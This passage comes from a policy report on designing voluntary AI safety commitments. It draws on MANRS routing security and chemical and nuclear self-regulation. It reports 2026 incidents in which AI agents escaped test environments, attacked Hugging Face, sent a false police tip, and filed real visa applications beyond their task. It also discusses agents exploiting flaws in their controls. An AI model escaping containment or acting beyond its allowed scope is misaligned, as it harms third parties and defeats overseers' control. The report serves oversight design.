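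Respondents to MANRS's 2026 survey wanted clearer requirements and stronger auditing but showed little demand for stricter rules. They slightly preferred that non-conforming participants stay on the list but receive bad publicity. Only 38 people answered, and most represented organisations that stricter rules would bind. A working group is now revising the operators' rules.

### Growth and the cost of keeping a list

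MANRS had 42 operators after two years, according to CIO's *What is MANRS and does your network have it?*. MANRS (2025) reported that the number rose from 904 to 1,012 during 2024. By June 2026, MANRS (2026) counted more than 1,300 participants across its programmes, although monthly growth had flattened.

These totals are a poor measure of coverage. Du and colleagues describe a recruitment drive in Brazil that brought in many small networks but only 0.24% of the internet's routed addresses. China Telecom alone brought in 4.0% when it joined in 2020. Companies also choose which of their networks to list. In May 2022, 117 participating organisations were announcing some of their addresses from networks outside the scheme, and eight of them announced all their addresses that way. An AI company could similarly sign up for its public products and leave out its internal research models.

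Keeping the list takes paid staff. On January 1, 2024, the Internet Society handed the secretariat to the Global Cyber Alliance, another non-profit. MANRS told its members that the move would help secure its finances for the long term. The Internet Society Foundation's *MANRS Initiative Succession* records a grant of $5.25 million to the new secretariat for the five years through 2028, or just over $1 million a year. MANRS is already looking for sponsors so that it can stay free to join. Frontier developers could easily afford a similar sum, but if they paid it themselves, they would be funding the body that decides whether to delist them.

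MANRS has also tried to develop a stricter tier. Robachevsky (2022), in *Call for Working Group Participation*, invited volunteers to explore "MANRS+", with tougher requirements and auditing. He hoped that customers would demand it, giving providers a commercial reason to comply. Four years later, the work had produced requirements that businesses could set for their internet suppliers, and MANRS was recruiting specialists to build a new programme around them. Demand has been slow to appear. MANRS says that companies outside telecommunications rarely see routing as their concern and seldom include it in their risk assessments or contracts.

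### Do participants behave better?

Du and colleagues made the fullest independent assessment. They compared networks that were participants on May 1, 2022 with non-participants, using public records of the routes that each network announced or passed on. Because filtering becomes harder as a network gains customers, they compared networks of similar size. Small networks had at most two customer networks, medium ones had 3 to 180, and large ones had more than 180.

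Participants did better at signing their routes. Among small networks, 61% of participants had valid signatures for every route they announced, compared with 25% of non-participants. Among medium networks, the figures were 42% and 24%. Participants as a group had signed 58% of their address space, and non-participants had signed 30%. But large participants did worse in the older registries, where the median one had valid entries for 64% of its routes, compared with 84% for large non-participants. This may be because networks that adopt signing stop maintaining their old records.

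The results for filtering were weaker. Du and colleagues reported that 83% of participating networks met the requirement, meaning that they passed on no faulty routes from their direct customers. But many of those networks had passed on no customer routes at all and so could not fail. Among the 435 that had, 301 met the standard, or 69%. The rate fell steeply with size:

| Participating networks that passed on customer routes | Number | Passed on no faulty ones |
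|---|---|---|
| Small | 104 | 97% |
| Medium | 307 | 65% |
| Large | 24 | 0% |

The standard is strict, since a network fails if it passes on even one faulty route among thousands. Only 2.5% of the routes that the median large participant passed on were faulty. No large participant exceeded 15%, while the worst large non-participant reached 41%. Medium-sized participants did no better than non-participants of similar size on routes that contradicted a signed record, which are the most clear-cut errors. Among the participants, 91% passed on no such routes, compared with 92% of the non-participants.

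These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the networks filter. Researchers can only see whether a bad route came through a network, not whether that network has a filter, so a network gets credit when another one further up the path has already removed the route. A follow-up, *Studying Conformance of MANRS Members* (Du, 2023), reported that 85% of members met both the filtering and the publishing requirements in November 2022.

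The record on anti-spoofing is worse. Du and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Matthew Luckie and others that found no evidence that participants were more likely than other networks to block forged addresses properly. *Martians Among Us* (2025) identified 6,922 networks that passed on traffic in 2023 with private or reserved addresses, which should never appear on the public internet. Of these networks, 359 took part in MANRS, and MANRS's data from May 2024 showed 235 of the 359 as conforming to the anti-spoofing action.

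The 359 is easy to overinterpret. Some of the 235 may have fixed their networks between 2023 and May 2024. The action is only a recommendation for most operators, and it covers traffic from their own users and simplest customers, not everything they carry. Size could explain why participants made up about 5% of the networks identified but only about 1% of all networks in Du's 2022 data. About 44% of participants were medium or large, compared with 6% of other networks, and larger networks carry more traffic from elsewhere. Still, the finding shows that being on the list does not guarantee that a network blocks bad traffic.

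### Did joining change anything?

None of this shows that MANRS caused the differences. An applicant must publish data for its routes and have a clean recent record before it can join, so participants would look better than average even if the scheme had changed no one's behaviour. Some operators may have done extra work to qualify, which would be an effect of the scheme, but others already met the requirements and only had to apply.

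Some evidence suggests that careful operators were simply more likely to join. Du and colleagues examined six participating companies that had fallen short on published data, and found that five of them also owned unlisted networks that fully met the standard. One company had listed a single network and left out 12, of which 11 conformed fully. These companies evidently did not need to list a network to run it well, although joining might have improved habits across the whole company.

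It is also unclear whether MANRS caused the growth in signing over time. Participants' share of signed addresses rose sharply after 2020, but Du and colleagues attribute this to a new programme for cloud providers and content networks, which brought in companies such as Amazon and Cloudflare. MANRS deserves some credit if those companies signed their routes in order to join, but if they would have signed anyway, the share rose only because the membership changed.

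China gives reason to doubt that joining MANRS leads networks to sign their routes. China Telecom joined in 2020, but IPinfo found that only 3.7% of China's addresses were in validly signed routes in September 2025. A year later the figure was 83%. Something other than China Telecom joining MANRS five years earlier caused that sudden rise. The low figure was not a breach, because China Telecom was free to use a registry instead of signing its routes.

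The contrast between signing and anti-spoofing could count in the scheme's favour. If participants were just more conscientious, one would expect them to do better at anti-spoofing too, even though it is optional, and Luckie's team found no sign that they did. Perhaps the obligation makes the difference. A less flattering explanation is that signing a route protects the network that signs it, whereas the benefit of blocking forged packets goes almost entirely to others. The game-theory models of shared risk would predict this pattern even without MANRS.

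A better study would follow the same networks before and after they joined MANRS, alongside similar networks that joined later. Such a study is feasible because the Internet Society gave Du and colleagues the joining dates. They planned to compare the number of routing incidents before and after MANRS launched.

The evidence that measurement by outsiders can change behaviour is firmer. Du and colleagues reported the faults they had found to six large participants, and five replied. Two had found the cause and said they would fix it, which the researchers confirmed, and the other three used the findings to investigate. MANRS had already been sending its participants private monthly reports. Three of the five companies read them but wanted information they could act on more easily, and the respondents from the other two did not know the reports existed.

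### How far the comparison with AI holds

Routing is unusually easy to observe. A route works only if a network announces it to others, so anyone can collect the announcements. In April 2026 somebody announced a false route to addresses belonging to Orange, the French telecoms company, and forged part of the path to hide its origin. Herdes, Walters and Zhang (2026), in *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs*, found the original message in public records. The path implied that an unused Orange network in France was buying its connection from a Mexican internet provider. This was so unlikely that they could work out roughly where the forgery began.

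AI developers leave no such trail. Even Hugging Face could not tell whose models had broken into its systems in July. An outsider can read a company's safety framework or try its released models, but cannot see whether its test machines are properly isolated or how well it guards its weights. Du and colleagues could assess hundreds of companies without asking permission, which nobody could do for AI laboratories.

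Anti-spoofing is a closer parallel to AI laboratory practice, because checking whether a network blocks forged packets usually requires a test from inside it. *Martians Among Us* used results for 8,431 networks, a small fraction of the total, and found that 2,617 let forged packets out. Anti-spoofing is also the action on which participants did no better than non-participants. That may be because it was optional or mostly benefits others, rather than because it is hard to observe. But many of the most important practices in AI would be equally hard to observe, so the anti-spoofing record is a better guide to what self-reporting would achieve than the record on the publishing requirement, which 95% of participating operators' networks met.

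The number of parties differs too. More than 70,000 networks announce routes, so MANRS can lose any one of its participants without much harm, and researchers have plenty of non-participants for comparison. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a single refusal could leave a large part of the risk uncovered, and if all of them joined, researchers would have no comparison group. Organisers would also find it harder to remove a company whose departure might end the scheme. But a few companies can negotiate face to face, and each can monitor all the others, which 1,300 participants cannot do.

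In routing, careful networks can contain the mistakes of careless ones. PCCW could have stopped Pakistan Telecom's false route at the first step. Enough networks now check signatures that, by IPinfo's count, a typical route that fails the check reaches only two of its observation points, while an ordinary route reaches almost 600. Much of the protection therefore comes from networks in the middle, whether or not the network at fault has made any commitment. AI developers are not positioned between a competitor and its victims in this way. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic could not have filtered the attack. Cloud providers and testing companies might be able to fill part of this role, but a commitment among developers alone would have to prevent lapses at their source.

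MANRS also benefited from a settled subject. Engineers had proposed its actions years before, and its founders had to get people to carry them out. The rules for operators have not changed since May 2021. A list of AI precautions written that month would have come more than two years before the first published safety frameworks and included nothing about agents breaking out of test environments. An AI scheme would need a way to revise its practices much more often, and participants might use each revision to weaken them.

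Effort and competition make the comparison even less favourable. MANRS chose actions that require little effort, and a network that filters its customers' routes doesn't obviously fall behind its rivals by doing so. Yet the largest networks struggled, and two operators told Du and colleagues that complicated business relationships and outdated equipment made the requirements hard to meet. OpenAI's tighter controls slowed its research, a much greater sacrifice for a company racing its competitors.

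False routes can do serious damage, and thieves have used them to steal cryptocurrency. But operators can withdraw a false route, usually within hours, and traffic then returns to normal. MANRS can therefore tolerate participants with published data for only 90% of their routes, and a gradual rise in the average is worth having. A similar tolerance might suit most of the AI incidents of 2026, which were also recoverable, but it would not suit the theft of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies.

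## Choosing the minimum practices

Unlike the founders of MANRS, the organisers of an AI scheme would start with too many candidate practices and little agreement about which matter most. In October 2026, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published ten voluntary practices that deal only with incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists nearly thirty steps within those ten. Outsiders would struggle to notice which of thirty promises a company had dropped, so the organisers need a way to pick a few.

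### Five questions

They can put the same questions to every candidate:

- Does the practice protect others, and not only the company that adopts it?
- Is there evidence that it works?
- Would two assessors, working separately, agree on whether a company had done it?
- Can the least-resourced important participant afford it?
- Will it still make sense after the next generation of models?

A developer already has good reason to protect itself, so nobody else needs it to promise sensible practices such as backing up research data.

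Organisers can ask whether the lack of a practice contributed to a known accident and whether something similar has worked in another industry, because evidence will rarely come from a controlled trial.

Asking whether two assessors would reach the same answer tests how clearly a practice is worded. In its safety framework, Meta promises to prevent the theft of its most dangerous models "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", and two honest assessors could easily disagree about what is commercially practicable. Organisers can find such problems early by giving two people the same records from past cases and comparing their answers.

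A participant is important if its absence would leave a serious risk uncovered, so the minimum practices need not be limited to what the smallest AI company in the market can afford. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes tying requirements to a developer's capability and reach, which would spare small and open-source projects the heaviest duties.

Precise wording can make a practice go out of date sooner. xAI's framework allows the company to deploy a system only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a particular public test. Any two assessors could agree on the result, but the rule will barely restrict deployment once every new model passes easily.

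Organisers could score each answer as good, partial or poor, but they should not add up the scores. With two points for "good" and one for "partial", a practice that does not protect others could still earn 8 points out of 10. It is better to decide in advance how to respond to each poor score. A practice that does not protect others is dropped, and one that assessors cannot agree about is redrafted. If an important participant cannot afford a practice, the organisers can begin with a less demanding version. If the evidence is thin or the practice may soon be out of date, they can adopt it with an early review date.

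### What developers already do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Its report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counts how many contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its framework | 12 |
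| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

These figures reflect what companies' documents say, not what the companies do, and promises under the same heading vary widely. Eleven companies agree that model weights need protecting, but they differ on whom to protect them from. xAI says its security is enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor". Microsoft promises protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders for its high-risk models. NVIDIA says it will initially limit access to essential staff and use "rigorous security protocols".

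Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the frameworks also concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies and governments would respond together when prevention fails. Other fields settle this in advance. International health rules, for instance, require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. According to Mengesha, the gap exists because the company preparing a response bears the cost while the benefits are spread widely, a kind of problem that shared commitments are supposed to solve.

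In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tried to fill part of this gap by signing a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the participants in the first trial. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged information about security flaws and collections of "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements but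 does not describe any.

The agreement lets members share information, but the Forum describes no deadline for doing so. The agreement covered all four developers involved in the Irregular accidents, yet Anthropic found its own cases only because of OpenAI's public report on the July break-in. A company cannot share information about an accident it has not noticed, so an information-sharing agreement is much more useful if the participants also have to look for accidents.

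### Six candidates

The table applies the five questions to six practices. It is an illustration, not an agreed standard, and other assessors could reasonably change several of the scores.

| Candidate practice | Protects others | Evidence | Assessors would agree | Affordable | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a test environment is isolated before risky agent tests | Good | Partial | Good | Good | Partial |
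| Notify affected parties and other developers of a serious incident within a fixed time | Good | Partial | Partial | Good | Good |
| Keep a contact who can be reached at any hour | Partial | Partial | Good | Good | Good |
| Protect model weights to a named security level | Good | Partial | Partial | Poor at high levels | Partial |
| Monitor models used inside the company | Good | Partial | Poor | Partial | Partial |
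| Publish a safety framework and every change to it | Partial | Poor | Good | Good | Good |

None of the six practices scores "good" for evidence, because the support for each comes from recent accidents and experience in other industries. Comparing developers that follow a practice with those that don't would be far more convincing.

The case for **isolation** is perhaps the strongest, since unwanted internet access contributed to so many of the 2026 accidents. A large developer can evidently work under such a restriction, as OpenAI said in October that it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. However, isolation may become less reliable as models improve. The US agencies advise operators to design their controls assuming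 that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them.

Long delays in recent incidents make the case for **notification**. On July 18 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, reports that the tip went undetected for 72 days and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that the Philadelphia police heard about the tip in early October. A rule that gave Anthropic 72 hours from detection would have made little difference, because nearly all of the delay came before that. A deadline therefore has to state when it starts, and the scheme also needs a limit on how long a company can leave its test records unexamined.

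Deadlines for reporting incidents can also be too short. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will send unreliable reports if a deadline assumes they have already found the cause of the incident. A scheme could avoid this by requiring a brief first notice saying what happened and which systems it affected, followed by a full explanation some weeks later.

Organisers would also have to define a serious incident. The US agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without being instructed to and that breaks its operator's limits. They exclude cases where an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. That distinction helps researchers who study why agents misbehave, but a company whose systems have been broken into needs to know either way. The duty to notify victims should therefore depend on what happened to them, whatever the cause.

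It is harder to decide whether a minimum practice should cover near-misses. Hoefer favours collecting them, because they can reveal a weakness before it does any damage. The Forum replies that broad reporting duties would make the important cases harder to notice, and it would leave most near-misses to voluntary sharing. The Forum's view seems right for a minimum practice, since participants would keep arguing about what had nearly happened. But leaving out near-misses does not justify a very high threshold for reporting actual incidents. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face was not serious enough to require a report under state law. A voluntary duty that covered it would go beyond what that law requires.

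**A contact who answers at any hour** costs little, and an assessor can check this by calling. It protects people only when someone has something to report. With a list of contacts, Hugging Face could have asked every major developer whether its models were responsible for the July break-in. OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible, but the question might have led it to investigate sooner.

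For **model weights**, "named security level" is ambiguous because companies define their levels differently. Google DeepMind's numbered levels follow those of RAND, a non-profit research organisation, while G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, has its own levels, numbered 1 to 4. A promise to reach "level 2" could therefore mean different things at the two companies, so anyone drafting a shared practice would have to state whose definition applies. The highest levels are also very expensive. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but says that the whole field must adopt it.

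RAND's work suggests that a voluntary scheme would struggle to protect models against hostile states. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, interviewed experts, and concluded that standards enforced by government had the best chance of providing this protection. A voluntary scheme could reasonably start with protection against criminals and insiders, which several companies already claim to provide.

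**Monitoring internal models** would address one of the largest gaps. Mehta argues that models used only inside a company are among the least regulated, because most rules take effect when a company releases a product. But "monitoring" is too vague for a minimum practice. A company that examines everything its agents do in real time and one that checks a sample of records once a month could both say they monitor their models. Noticing a problem is also not enough, as OpenAI's unheeded warning signs before July showed. A redrafted practice would have to specify what the company must examine, how soon, and who must act on an alarm.

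**Publishing a framework** is the easiest of the six practices to check, but it offers the least protection. It would also add little for companies covered by California's Senate Bill 53, which already requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Other participants would benefit mainly from being able to see when a competitor had lowered its standards.

Based on these scores, the organisers could adopt isolation, notification and the contact point immediately, and include publication because it is cheap. They would need to redraft the monitoring practice and choose an affordable starting level for protecting model weights.

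### Turning a promise into a duty

"We will test our models safely" commits a company to nothing that an outsider could check. To make it a duty, the drafters have to specify what triggers it, what the company must do, by when, what record it must keep and who is responsible. A first attempt might look like this:

| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The company is about to test an AI agent's ability to break into computer systems. |
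| Action | Someone who did not build the test environment lists every service the agent can contact, confirms that none of them can reach the internet, and tries to open several public websites from inside. |
| Deadline | The check takes place in the 24 hours before the test. |
| Record | The company keeps a time-stamped log of the check for two years, where the agent cannot alter it. |
| Responsible person | A named senior manager outside the testing team signs the log before the test starts. |

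The periods are only examples. The drafters can then try the text on past accidents. In OpenAI's July test, trying to open a website would probably have revealed nothing, but the list of services would have included the package manager through which the models got out, so the environment would have failed the check. In the Irregular cases, opening a single website would have exposed the unintended connection within minutes. The draft still needs a sentence saying who must carry out the check when a contractor runs the test.

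Another case shows that the trigger is too narrow. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. According to Hoefer, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic was not testing whether the model could break into anything, so the first draft would not have applied. A better trigger is any test or training run in which an agent acts without a person approving each step.

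That trigger covers many more runs, so a new check before each one would be a heavy burden. The US agencies let a single risk assessment cover several runs, and the same approach could work here as long as the environment doesn't change.

Some tests also need the internet, as Irregular has argued. For these, the agencies recommend a strict list of permitted addresses and a monitored gateway through which all traffic must pass, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. With these changes, the duty might read:

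> Before an AI agent acts in a test or training run without a person approving each step, someone who did not build the environment must list every service the agent can contact and try to reach the internet from inside it. The agent may reach only outside addresses that a named senior manager has approved for that run, and only through a monitored gateway. The check must be no more than seven days old, and the company must repeat it after any change to the network, the agent's tools or its passwords. The manager must sign a time-stamped record before the run starts, even if a contractor is running it, and the company must keep the record for two years where the agent cannot alter it. If the agent reaches any other address, the company must stop the run within one hour of finding out and repeat the check before restarting.

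An assessor could work through each sentence using the company's records. The added time looks modest. If a check took two hours, it would add about 3% to 4% to the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular typically needs for a set of tests, and less if one check covered several sets.

The duty would still not guarantee isolation, because a capable agent may find a route that a person missed. The agencies suggest using AI systems as well as people to look for weaknesses, provided that the search cannot harm critical systems. A later version of the practice could require such a search.

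### How high to set the floor

Once organisers have settled the wording, they still have to decide how much to require. According to METR's figures, three elements appear in all twelve companies' frameworks. If a scheme required only those three, every company could join immediately without changing its framework, but the scheme might do nothing more than endorse existing practice. If it required all nine elements, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft would qualify as their frameworks stood. Others, including Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, would have to change their frameworks or stay out.

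Mitch and colleagues predict that a voluntary, industry-led certification scheme would probably choose lenient requirements to avoid discouraging companies from joining, and they rate the security it would achieve as "medium-low". They also see an advantage in industry leadership, because companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them. These judgements come from case studies and interviews, since no such scheme exists yet for AI.

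People who favour a low minimum standard can point out that it changes the behaviour of the least careful companies, which may be the most dangerous ones, and that it brings all the companies into the same discussions. Their opponents answer that a weak standard can do harm, because customers and governments may take membership as proof of safety and stop asking for more.

Whether a strict or a lenient practice is better depends partly on the kind of risk. Suppose that twelve developers are equally likely to cause an accident. Six would accept a strict practice that cuts each participant's risk by 30%, and all twelve would accept a lenient one that cuts it by 10%. The strict practice would reduce the expected number of accidents by 15% and the lenient one by 10%, so the strict practice is better. The lenient practice is better against theft, which is closer to a weakest-link problem, because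 the strict one would leave six easy targets while the lenient one would make all twelve developers a little harder to steal from.

This suggests setting the minimum separately for each practice. A scheme could set a strict standard for test isolation, accepting that some developers will refuse it, but start with a modest standard for protecting weights that nearly all of them can meet. The participant list would then have to show which practices each company had accepted. Otherwise, companies would get credit for strict practices they had refused.

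### Raising the floor on a schedule

It would be unwise to assume that a scheme's minimum practices will become stricter unless its founders arrange for it. MANRS, for example, has not changed its rules for network operators since 2021. Yet the usual response to disputes over the minimum is that a scheme can start low and become stricter later. The reasoning is that companies will join while the demands are easy, and that leaving later is more embarrassing than never having joined.

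The most important condition is that participants agree, when they join, to later increases in the minimum practices. For example, a notification practice could begin by requiring notice within 72 hours of detection. A year later, it could also require companies to examine the records of every agent test within seven days. The second step would cost more, but it would address the long delays before detection, which the first step does not. If each increase needs a new agreement, a few reluctant companies can block it just by doing nothing. If it instead takes effect automatically unless a large majority votes to postpone it, companies that want a delay have to argue for one in front of the others.

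Each step must also be achievable. A sensible rule would schedule only practices that at least one participant already carries out, and give smaller companies time and shared tools to catch up. Under this rule, Google DeepMind's level 4 would not be scheduled until a participant could show that it had reached that level.

A fixed review timetable may be too slow for AI. Mehta proposes reviewing reporting requirements at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk. Mehta bases this on the Basel rules for banks, which regulators have revised repeatedly. Mehta would also tighten a developer's controls when one of its models crossed a capability threshold announced in advance, without waiting for the next review. Nobody has tried this with AI developers, and it would give them some reason to avoid tests that might show a model had crossed the threshold.

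Someone has to run the reviews, and participants who write their own rules will be tempted to postpone the expensive rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported plan by the three companies for a body modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could set and raise minimum practices, but its independence would depend on who appointed its members and whether the companies could overrule them.

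Even a well-designed schedule will sometimes cause a member to leave the scheme. The organisers should decide beforehand which departures they could tolerate for each practice. Losing one developer out of twelve would be acceptable if it allowed a much stricter rule on test isolation. The same loss might not be justified for a stricter rule on protecting weights if the company that left held a model worth stealing.

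## Admitting, listing and removing participants

A company that leaves a scheme creates the same gap as one that never joined, so organisers should write the rules for joining and leaving together. *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash's study of voluntary programmes at the US Environmental Protection Agency, identifies the main difficulty as attracting members without relaxing requirements. The good a programme does depends on both how many members it has and how much it requires of them.

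### Rules for joining

Eligibility should depend on risk, so a good rule would admit any company that trains models above a stated level of capability, whether or not it sells them, and any contractor that tests such models. Contractors should be included because a developer may depend on them to carry out its precautions, as the Irregular accidents showed. Admitting every company that works with AI would fill the list with firms that build products on other companies' models and have no dangerous tests to isolate, while a list limited to the founders may be out of date within a year.

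The whole company should join, including its subsidiaries. MANRS lets operators leave out some of their networks. Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's environmental and safety programme, had a similar gap. In a few cases, only one of a company's plants or business units belonged, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

Organisers also have to decide whether applicants must comply before they join. MANRS checks applicants first, whereas Responsible Care let companies join and then comply. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership in 1989. But it set no deadline for compliance until 1996, when it gave members until the end of 1999, as Nash recounts in *Industry Codes of Practice*. A founding member could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation for ten years before the association expected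 it to have every practice in place.

Checking companies before admitting them keeps out those that want only the credit for joining, but it takes time. Mitch and colleagues outline an industry-led scheme in which a developer would register its models, assess itself, and pass an outside audit and a committee review before its name appeared in a public registry. The applicant might have no duties while it waited. One compromise is to list a new company as "joining" and publish a date, perhaps six months away, by which it must comply or be removed from the list. From the first day, it could take on easy duties, such as providing a contact who answers at any hour.

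### What the list shows and who keeps it

The simplest list contains only names. A more useful one gives a status for each practice, as in this entry for an imaginary developer:

| Practice | Status | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environments | Compliant | All agent tests, including contractors' | Outside assessor, March |
| Incident notification | Under warning: one late notice | All models | Company's own report, May |
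| Round-the-clock contact | Compliant | Whole company | Test call, May |
| Protection of model weights | Not accepted | None | None |

A customer can see from this entry that the company has promised nothing about protecting its weights, and that the notification record is based on the company's own account. The drawback is that the company can dispute every cell. Publishing a status can also help attackers, since "non-compliant" beside weight protection would point thieves to an easy target. The organisers could delay publishing a security failing for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while the company fixes it.

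In June 2000 the chemical association's board decided to rank its 191 members on some aspects of their performance, but to send the ranking only to members. Members could use it to put pressure on the lowest-ranked companies, but customers and neighbours could not.

That board consisted of chemical company executives, which made it a poor judge of its own members. King and Lenox suggest that sanctions may have to come from "informed outsiders", people with no competitive interest in the outcome who can still investigate a company properly. They point to the Motion Picture Association of America, which leaves film ratings to an independent board. Similarly, participants in an AI scheme could help write the practices, while a separate panel with no current employees of any developer decided who was keeping them. Developers would then have less chance to use the list against a rival, a use that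 could also break competition law.

### Warning, suspension and removal

If an assessor found that a developer had run agent tests without checking the environment first, the secretariat would send a warning naming the practice and setting out the evidence. The developer might have 14 days to reply and 60 days to fix the problem. If it missed the second deadline, the list would show it as suspended for that practice. If it had still done nothing six months later, it would lose its place on the list. It could appeal against suspension or removal. A company that hid an incident or falsified a record would go straight to suspension, because more time would not solve the problem.

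Suspension should follow automatically unless the panel votes to delay it. Trade associations depend on their members' fees, so they have a reason to keep postponing a decision to suspend. Nash found that the chemical association began contacting lagging members in 1996 and that some reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association said it had expelled nobody.

A company can also resign to avoid being suspended. If it can leave quietly, outsiders will not know whether it left for this reason or on principle. The list should therefore keep the names of former participants and record whether any case against them was open when they left.

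Marking a company as non-compliant is sometimes better than removing it. A removed developer is no longer committed to telling others promptly about an accident, and others most need that notice from careless developers. Removal makes more sense when a company has stopped cooperating altogether, or when keeping it on the list would mislead people about the other participants.

### How a listing works, and how it fails

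A public list lets customers prefer listed suppliers, investors ask why a company is missing, and engineers work elsewhere. Other participants can also put pressure on a company. The chemical association regarded reputation and shaming as its most effective tools, and it held thousands of meetings and forums a year where leading firms could find lagging ones and negotiate with them.

For a voluntary commitment to work, outsiders must be able to tell careful participants from careless ones. If they cannot, membership makes companies look more alike than they are, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". A company with a poor record then has a particular reason to join, because after an accident it can point to its membership as proof that it was not negligent. Economists call this adverse selection, in which the terms of an arrangement attract the participants its organisers least want.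 There is also moral hazard, in which companies take less care because membership already protects them from blame.

Responsible Care was a good place to look for both problems. The chemical industry set it up after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every large chemical company. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it let each company choose its own targets. Each member assessed itself every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it.

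King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical companies and 3,606 of their plants from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic emissions that US plants must file with the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these companies owned about a third of the plants.

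Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and type were more likely to belong, as were those in dirtier branches of the industry. So were large companies and those with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which names and brands they recognised.)

Members did not improve faster after joining. In the simpler comparisons, they improved more slowly than non-members by 0.045 points a year at company level, a small gap given the standard deviation of 0.8 points between companies. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a method that removes lasting differences between companies. That method uses only data from companies that joined or left during the period, so it is less likely to detect a real effect, but it produced no evidence of a benefit either.

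A before-and-after comparison gives a similar result. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. One possible reason is that the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it, but King and Lenox did not test this.

Emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years, so the study does not show that members were getting worse. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than others, which would have made them look dirtier. The study also did not measure accidents, the danger that had prompted the programme. Even so, it is the best evidence available on a scheme with a public membership and no penalties, and it found no gain from membership on the measure the public cared about most.

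By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The results from 1987 to 1996 therefore come from the earlier version, which had no sanctions. An AI scheme that relied on self-reports would resemble that version more than the later one.

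### Whether expulsion helps

To look for the effect of penalties, Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Lenox (2003) reports in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that firms that polluted more tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that did not comply.

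This fits the idea that a credible threat of expulsion keeps out companies that only want to deflect criticism. But four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations, and Lenox presents this explanation as speculation. The programmes also differed in other ways. For instance, textile manufacturers could belong to their trade association without adopting its environmental code. Nash found that only about a third adopted it, and most of those supplied brands, such as The Gap and Levi's, that had their own codes. A programme like that could attract cleaner firms even if it never expelled anyone.

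Expulsion is also a penalty only if the company loses something by it. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* uses ten years of data on chemical firms to examine why companies stayed in Responsible Care. The evidence suggests they took part to sustain an institution that helped the whole industry, rather than to gain something reserved for members. A company expelled from such a programme would still benefit from the industry's better reputation. An AI scheme would face the same problem if it mainly reassured the public about AI companies in general.

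### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear companies gave much more power to a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They set it up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when part of a reactor core melted. INPO sends teams that include experienced plant operators to inspect its members' plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes a transformation in the industry's safety standards and management after the accident, and calls the success of self-regulation surprising.

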